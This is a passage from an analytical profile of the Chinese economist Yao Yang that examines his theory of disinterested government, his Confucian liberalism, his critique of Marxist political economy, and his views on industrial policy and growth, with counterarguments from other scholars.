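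The journalist Joshua Cooper Ramo introduced the term "Beijing Consensus" in 2004, emphasising policy experiments, social stability and China's ability to hold its own against stronger powers (Yao 2015, *Beijing Consensus*). Other writers turned the phrase into a label for state capitalism under an authoritarian government. In *Beijing Consensus or Washington Consensus* (2011), Yao called both this picture and the picture of the Washington Consensus as free-market doctrine inaccurate. He has also pointed out that the state intervened far more before 1978, when the economy did much worse. In *The Myth of the Beijing Consensus* (2010), the political scientist Scott Kennedy likewise argued that even Ramo's original version misdescribes China's reforms.

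But Yao's comparison with the years before 1978 shows only that state control without markets failed. Supporters of the Beijing Consensus can argue that the state helped once markets existed. They can cite Yao's own *Foreign Affairs* article, which says that close to half of Chinese government revenue went on capital investment, against less than 8% in most advanced democracies. Yao thought that so much state investment would eventually crowd out private firms, but it may still have helped in the earlier decades. Yukon Huang, a former World Bank director for China, took a position between the two camps in a 2011 article for the Carnegie Endowment, comparing China's approach to that of development banks such as the World Bank.

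### Does growth win promotion?

A different explanation starts with local officials. The central government controls their careers but gives them wide freedom over the local economy. If it promotes those who deliver growth, a city's Party secretary has good reason to build roads and court investors, especially when the secretary of the next city is doing the same. This explains why officials hundreds of miles from Beijing worked so hard to carry out sensible policies, whereas Yao's theory explains only why a neutral central leadership may want them.

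The two explanations are compatible. Competition for promotion encourages growth only if the leaders who decide promotions want growth and do not favor their friends, and Yao's theory is about those leaders. The competition also helps explain some of the harm that accompanied growth. Yao complained in 2010 that local governments behaved like corporations, and his 2009 paper linked too much emphasis on growth to pollution and a weaker safety net.

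It is hard to show that economic growth helps officials win promotion. An official in a booming port may look talented because of the port, or the leadership may have sent him there because it already planned to promote him. One solution is to follow officials who move between cities. If growth repeatedly picks up after the same person arrives, that person probably deserves some of the credit.

Yao has worked on these questions for more than a decade. He and Zhang Muyang published a study in Chinese of officials' performance and promotion in 2013, and one in English on city leaders and economic growth in 2015. In 2022 Yao, Wang Zhaoguang and Zhang Junni wrote about the trade-off between competence and loyalty in choosing officials, which arises because a superior may prefer a mediocre ally to a talented official who could become a rival.

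This trade-off matters for both theories. If loyalty decides who is promoted, officials have less reason to pursue growth, and the leadership is favouring its own people. Evidence that able officials are promoted would support the promotion account more directly than the theory of disinterested government, because a biased ruler also wants capable staff.

### Was the government ever disinterested, and did it remain so?

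China's income equality in 1978 does not mean that political power was equal. The household registration system had kept villagers out of the cities since 1958, and Yao's 2009 paper describes how the state subsidised urban workers' food, housing and health care while low farm prices moved resources from the countryside to the cities. Without democracy, as He and Yao accept, the Party could ignore the villagers' greater numbers. The model can accommodate this, because villagers were poorer as well as weaker. But the explanation then depends on power being proportional to wealth, which makes Yao's emphasis on equality harder to justify.

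The timing is also a problem. China was already equal in the 1950s, but its government did not become disinterested for another two decades. Yao argues that the Party still saw itself as the representative of workers and peasants, and had to learn from the failure of class struggle. It then changed its ideology in stages, and in 2002 it claimed to represent "the vast majority" of the people. Yao and He deal with the delay by assuming that China's leaders became pragmatic after 1978. Equality may have made reform easier, but the new leadership's pragmatism could explain much of what the theory attributes to equality.

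In other models, equality between groups can be harmful. In a 2007 model by Gerard Padró i Miquel, later Yao's co-author on village elections, people tolerate a bad ruler from their own group because removing him might let a rival group take over. The more evenly matched the groups are, the greater this risk, and the more the ruler can get away with. Padró i Miquel and Yao reply that the ruler in their model belongs to neither group, as they believe was true of South Korea under Park Chung-hee and of China. The effect of equality in China then depends on whether the Communist Party stands apart from society or is itself one of the groups competing for society's resources.

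Yao himself had doubts about this. In the 2010 article he warned that the government, its cronies and state-controlled firms were "forming strong and exclusive interest groups". City dwellers earned about three and a half times as much as villagers. He thought growth alone would not keep people content for much longer, and that there was "no alternative to greater democratization" if the Party wanted growth and stability. He added that a more open government could remain disinterested if democratic institutions kept the most powerful groups in check.

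China's average income has risen well above the $3,000 to $8,000 range in which Yao feared growth would stall, and the Party has still not opened up the political system. His later research on villages found that the state was taking power back from elected leaders.

The government did respond to rural discontent in other ways. From 2003 it abolished farm taxes, which raised rural incomes by close to 4% on average, and it began to subsidise rural health care. Yao and He attribute these policies partly to farmers' protests and tax evasion. In their model, a ruler makes such concessions once inequality has grown too large. This makes the theory hard to disprove, because it can explain both neutral policies and policies that favour a particular group. A convincing test would need to measure each group's power and productivity before looking at what the government gave it.

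Yao still holds the theory. His faculty page in Shanghai lists the book *The Theory of Disinterested Governments* first among his works. The book is probably recent, since his August 2025 CV does not mention it, even among his forthcoming books. The plural "Governments" fits his long-standing view that the theory applies beyond China.

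## Positions on Confucian politics, Marxism and economic policy

Yao began writing about Confucianism in about 2015. His theory of disinterested government explained why the Communist Party had chosen good economic policies, but the Party's official doctrine was still Marxist and did not fit those policies well. In December 2016 he published a magazine article titled "China's System Needs a 'New Narrative'", and he has since looked for one in the Confucian classics. In an April 2020 interview he suggested that China might get on better with the United States if it called itself Confucian instead of Communist. David Ownby, a historian at the University of Montreal, at first wondered whether Yao was joking, as Ownby recalls in his introduction to Yao and Qin's *An Analysis of Confucian Liberalism* (2021).

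Yao's co-author Qin Zizhong is a younger scholar of Confucianism who teaches at Hainan University's institute of Marxism, as Ownby notes in *Yao Yang on Rebuilding China's Political Philosophy*. He and Yao have co-written several long articles and a 2024 book on good government. The main English collection of Yao's work is *China and the West* (2023), for which Ownby translated essays on Confucianism and the Party along with pieces about Yao's family and home village.

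### Confucian liberalism

The historian Ge Zhaoguang notes in *If Horses Had Wings* that mainland China's "New Confucians" now rival its liberals and its New Left as an intellectual force. Yao and Qin want to repair liberalism with Confucian ideas, but they say most Confucian scholars in China oppose any reconciliation with liberalism.

They reduce it to three principles: society exists for individuals, individuals decide how to live, and everyone is equal in both respects. They accept these as ideals but have doubts about equality, because people in fact differ in talent, upbringing and effort, and so in what they can make of their freedom.

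Yao and Qin measure freedom by the range of choices a person has, so they reject the classical liberal view that freedom from coercion is enough. They imagine a child with an IQ of 150 in the mountains of Guizhou, a poor province in the south-west. Nobody stops him from studying, but the village school is bad, no teacher notices his gift, and he farms for the rest of his life. In *The White-Haired Girl*, a famous revolutionary drama, a landless tenant borrows from his landlord and pledges his daughter as a servant if he cannot repay. He signs the contract himself, but only because he has almost no other choice.

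They also reject the left-liberal remedy of making people's opportunities ever more equal, arguing that no government knows what each person needs or could afford to provide it. Their alternative builds on the claim of Mencius, the Confucian philosopher, that anyone can become a sage. In this view, people share the same moral potential but become different through effort and circumstance. They argue that society should give everyone a decent start and then let ability and virtue determine rank, and that only people with the same qualifications are equals in politics.

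| Level | What it includes | Who may enter |
|---|---|---|
| First | Schools, businesses, social groups; freedom of speech and choice | Everyone |
| Second | Elections and political representation | People with the required ability and virtue |
| Third | Government office | People who meet a higher standard |

This scheme keeps much of liberalism. Confucius taught people not to do to others what they would not want done to themselves, and to help others improve. Yao and Qin put the first rule above the second in law, so that officials cannot use moral improvement as an excuse for coercion. They also favour the rule of law and admit that traditional China had no system of rights to protect the individual. That admission partly answers the old charge that Confucianism leaves no room for freedom and always ends in authoritarian rule. *The Promise of Confucian Liberty*, published in Law & Liberty,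 also disputes this charge.

Their social policy would compensate people whose disability or family poverty keeps them from a worthwhile life, but it would not compensate someone of average gifts for having to work harder than a brilliant neighbour. They think the philosopher John Rawls, who allowed inequalities only if they benefit the worst off, paid too little attention to personal responsibility.

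Yao and Qin drop the equal vote. They compare the political qualifications they propose to a university entrance exam, but a student who fails the exam does not have to obey those who pass, while a citizen without a vote has to obey laws that other people make. Someone must also define virtue and mark the test, and if sitting officials do it, they can fail their critics.

Defenders of democracy add that people vote partly to protect themselves, and that they need no qualifications to know when they are hungry. The economist Amartya Sen, on whom Yao and Qin rely for their account of famine, has argued that no functioning democracy has ever suffered a major famine, because an elected government that ignored one would risk losing office.

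Yao's own research also suggests this. Villagers did not have to pass a test to vote in the 1980s and 1990s, and their elections brought more of the public works they wanted. His CV lists two talks he gave at Nankai University on 10 March 2025, one to philosophers on the Confucian basis for selecting the able and virtuous, and one to economists on how village elections reduce the capture of local government.

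### The case against one person, one vote

In *Rebuilding China's Political Philosophy*, an essay written after Donald Trump's election and the Brexit vote, Yao blamed the troubles of Western democracy on liberalism itself. He argued that voters differ in knowledge and judgment, so a system that gives their opinions equal weight will often govern badly. In his account, America's founders understood this and built a mixed system, in which electors chose the president and state legislatures chose the senators. Over time the democratic parts grew at the expense of the elite ones, and the countries that became democracies in the 1990s copied the voting without the checks.

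Yao's historical argument is weak. Most new democracies in Eastern Europe chose parliamentary or semi-presidential government, often with a constitutional court, rather than copying the United States. Trump is also an awkward example, because he lost the popular vote in 2016 and won through the Electoral College, one of the founders' devices for elite control. Yao says it no longer serves its original purpose, but one person, one vote would have elected Trump's opponent.

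Yao also relies on a theorem that Sen published in 1970. In Sen's example, a prude would like nobody to read a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, but he would rather read it himself than let his libertine neighbour read it. The neighbour would most like the prude to read it, and failing that would like to read it himself. If each man has the right to decide what he reads, the neighbour reads the book and the prude does not, although both would prefer the reverse.

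Yao concludes that private rights conflict with equality, because he treats respect for unanimous wishes as a form of egalitarianism. But a dictatorship can also respect unanimous wishes, since the dictator shares any wish that everyone has. Sen's theorem is a problem for anyone who values both private rights and unanimous wishes, and a Confucian government would face it too.

Yao considers the Communist Party already a meritocracy in the Confucian tradition. Selecting officials is one of its main tasks, and he cites research, including his own, that abler officials are promoted more often. In *Yao Yang on Chinese Economists' Contributions to Economics*, a translated chapter from a 2023 book, he says that a single official's decision can raise or lower a country's growth by one or two percentage points. He thinks bodies such as the World Bank worry too much about restraining officials and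 too little about motivating them.

We can infer little about China's top leaders from evidence about city officials. Francis Fukuyama, the American political scientist whose doubts about democracy open Yao's essay, has written about the "bad emperor" problem, in which a capable bureaucracy without outside checks serves a bad ruler as efficiently as a good one. Yao would presumably answer that the Party selects for virtue as well as ability, but virtue is much harder to measure than economic growth, and the public cannot remove a leader who turns out to lack it.

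He has not always sounded content with selection from above. In a March 2018 column in China-US Focus' *Commentaries by Yao Yang*, he predicted that as Chinese people grew richer, they would "almost certainly" want more freedom and a government that answered to them. The scheme he and Qin published three years later offers more freedom but is much vaguer about accountability.

### Marxism and common prosperity

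Yao's criticism of official economics is blunter. In 2021 he wrote in *Beijing Cultural Review* that Marxist political economy, one of the foundations of Party doctrine, was out of date. He repeated this in an interview with the magazine *China Entrepreneur* just after the October 2022 Party congress. Pekingnology published an English translation, *Yao Yang on China's ideology, economy, & policymaking*.

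Yao said that everything China had been doing would be wrong by the standards of traditional Marxist theory. He argued that phrases such as "capital exploits workers" frighten the people whose investment the country needs. He defended profit by arguing that capital comes from past work and that its owners take risks. Nobody calls it unjust, he added, when a graduate earns more because of a degree, though that is also a return on an earlier investment.

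A Marxist would ask whose past work produced the capital. Marx held that capital grows out of the unpaid labour of employees, so showing that somebody once worked for it does not answer his objection. Yao and Qin had written a year earlier that employers have power over workers when jobs are scarce, and that early capitalism paid workers less than their worth. Yao can consistently say that profit is legitimate and that bargaining power is unequal, but then some of the old Marxist theory is still useful.

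His proposed replacement keeps Marxist philosophy as a guide and takes most of its political content from Confucianism. Xi Jinping declared in July 2021 that Marxism should be combined with China's "fine traditional culture", and the 2022 Party congress repeated the formula, so Yao could present the change he proposed as loyal to the Party. China had markets in the Song dynasty, about a thousand years ago, and Yao argues that the reforms after 1978 therefore recovered a Chinese tradition and imported nothing from the West.

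Ownby (2024) cites Yao as a good example of intellectuals who use the Party's interest in tradition to steer the Party away from nationalism, populism and a return to Maoism. But tradition is just as useful to people who want the opposite. Chinese emperors ruled without elections or independent courts, and a Party that prefers obedience can also quote Confucius to justify it.

Yao also interprets "common prosperity", the official aim of reducing inequality, in Confucian terms. Confucius said that a ruler should worry less about scarcity than about uneven distribution, yet he also approved of working to get rich. Yao reconciles these views by treating equality as the goal for society and reward for effort as the rule for individuals. He accepts that an honest industrialist may multiply his earnings tenfold, but thinks the state should invest in ordinary people so that they can earn more. He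 reckoned that fair education would achieve 70% of common prosperity by itself. Only about half of China's pupils went on from junior to academic senior high school in 2022, and he wanted more to have the chance.

The 70% is a figure of speech. As a remedy, schooling takes a generation to work and does not help a 65-year-old farmer. Part of a degree's value also comes from its scarcity, so a degree may benefit graduates less as their numbers grow.

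The labour economist Cai Fang would go further than Yao. In June 2026 he proposed living wages, pensions for all older people regardless of contributions, and broader income support, according to Pekingnology's *Cai Fang's prescription for AI job disruption in China*. He was writing about artificial intelligence, not responding to Yao, but his measures would reach people too old to benefit from better schools.

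### Who should pick the technologies

American export controls have made technology a matter of security in China, and the 2022 congress called for a new system to mobilise the whole nation behind breakthroughs. Yao told his interviewer that he would rather call it "a new-type industrial policy". He recalled the Third Front, Mao's programme of moving industry to the remote interior from 1964 in case of war. He said it achieved something, but the same money would have done more for the economy in coastal areas and the main inland cities. He concluded that preparing for disaster should be Plan B and not take over the economy.

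Yao believes state support suits industries where the technical direction is clear and the cost is bearable, such as semiconductors. He said China had done well with electric cars and had built the world's largest solar industry, but that the solar effort had involved enormous waste and some people had stolen the subsidies.

His solution is a fund of funds. The government raises the money and chooses the field, private investment funds choose the companies, and officials do not intervene. Companies outside the programme must remain free to compete. Investors also need large rewards when a company goes public, because most of their investments fail. An investor who puts 1 million yuan into each of ten companies and loses everything on nine must get 10 million back from the tenth to break even.

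This is a sensible division of labour, but the middlemen can also fail. China set up a national semiconductor fund in 2014 under a separate management company, and in July 2022 anti-corruption investigators opened a case against the fund's head. Private managers investing the state's money also have less reason to be careful than people investing their own.

Zhang Weiying, another economist at Peking University, opposes industrial policy altogether. In a 2016 public debate with Justin Yifu Lin, he argued that nobody can foresee which innovations will succeed, so officials who back particular industries are gambling with public money. Yao is closer to Lin, whom he praises in his 2023 book for bringing industrial policy back into discussion. Yao's rule about clear technical directions answers part of Zhang's objection, but it also limits the state to catching up with technologies that others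 have already developed. A country that reaches the technological frontier will have no such technologies left to pursue.

Yao was not worried about the size of China's internet companies, since a large firm is not necessarily a monopoly. He advised them to restrain themselves and keep at least two rivals in business. That is a lot to expect of a company that could take the whole market, and a competition authority would be a more reliable safeguard.

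### Growth, overcapacity and demand

In the same interview Yao put China's potential growth at about 5.5% a year for the near future, mainly because the country saved 45% of its income. He calculated that income per person had to grow by at least 4.8% a year to double between 2020 and 2035, slightly more than the 4.7% that doubling in fifteen years requires. He saw the danger in policy, where officials had forced borrowers to cut their debts and tightened asset-management rules too abruptly, an "overdose" that shook the markets.

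Growth then fell short of 5.5%. By official figures the economy grew by 3% in 2022, when covid lockdowns closed whole cities, by 5.2% in 2023 and by 5% in 2024. In a January 2024 article in China-US Focus, Yao conceded that the past year had been disappointing but thought it far too soon to write off China's resilience. The 5.5% figure looks optimistic, though it could still be right, since an economy can grow more slowly than its potential when people are not spending.

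Michael Pettis, who teaches finance at Peking University, sees the high saving rate as the problem. He argues that households save so much partly because they receive too small a share of national income, and that China has kept growth up by borrowing for projects that do not pay for themselves. If he is right, a 45% saving rate does not guarantee future growth, because the country is running out of good uses for the money. He and Yao disagree about how much worthwhile investment remains, and Yao is more optimistic because he is confident in industrial upgrading.

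When US Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen complained in Beijing in April 2024 that subsidies had led China to build too many factories for electric cars and clean energy, Yao agreed that there was too much capacity but denied that subsidies were the root cause. Weak spending at home is an obvious alternative explanation, since factories that cannot sell to Chinese households will look for buyers abroad. In March 2022, Yao had called reviving consumption a major challenge.

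Still, the subsidies were large. The American political scientist Scott Kennedy estimated in June 2024 that China had given its electric-vehicle industry roughly $230 billion in support since 2009, though he also credited its companies with making better cars. Yao himself had complained in 2022 about waste and subsidy theft in the solar industry. Subsidies can easily lead companies to build factories that then sit idle because demand is weak.

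In April 2020, early in the pandemic, Yao said that the economy's basic problem was a lack of demand and that the government should give money to ordinary people. Two months later he wrote in *Global Times* that China did not need to copy the loose monetary policies of Europe and America. His call for cash payments is slightly at odds with his preference for giving people the means to support themselves, though an emergency payment differs from a permanent benefit.

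Yao returned to these themes in a 2024 article on the goals of China's socialist welfare system and in February 2025, when he criticised Trump's new tariffs in *China Daily*. After his move to Shanghai, he discussed "involution", the Chinese term for destructively fierce competition, with Kennedy on *China's Economic Progress and Challenges*, a podcast from the Washington think tank CSIS. Involution is the domestic side of China's overcapacity, in which too many firms cut prices to survive and their profits and wages suffer.

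### Adviser and commentator

Yao told The Wire China, a magazine on Chinese business, that leading academics in China have a closer relationship with government than their American counterparts. His CV lists some of his own dealings with the government. In 2012 the State Council research office's bulletin for decision-makers carried an article by him and Wang Min on curing economic imbalances through financial reform. In July 2016 he presented two suggestions on the economy at a symposium held by Premier Li Keqiang, and in December 2018 he lectured to a study session at the State Council's general office.

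In his CV, Yao also marks two pieces as having received a *pishi*, a leader's written comment on a document, from Xi Jinping. One is a 2017 newspaper article on whether small-scale farming was obsolete. The other is a May 2020 interview in which Yao defended an 8 trillion yuan stimulus but warned local governments to borrow more carefully. Leaders can use a *pishi* to order action, ask for a study or merely express interest. Yao does not say what Xi wrote, so the entries show that his work reached Xi but not whether it changed anything.

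Kennedy calls Yao one of China's most influential economists, and the publisher of *China and the West* credits him with "great influence" on policymakers, though publishers often make such claims. Yao himself told a Chinese magazine in 2014 that think tanks matter chiefly for their influence on the public. His columns and interviews fit that view, and they are much easier to trace than private advice.

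Yao has sought the most change in ideology, where the Party has moved some way towards traditional culture. But Xi had endorsed that shift before Yao cited it in 2022, and Marxism remains the Party's guiding doctrine.
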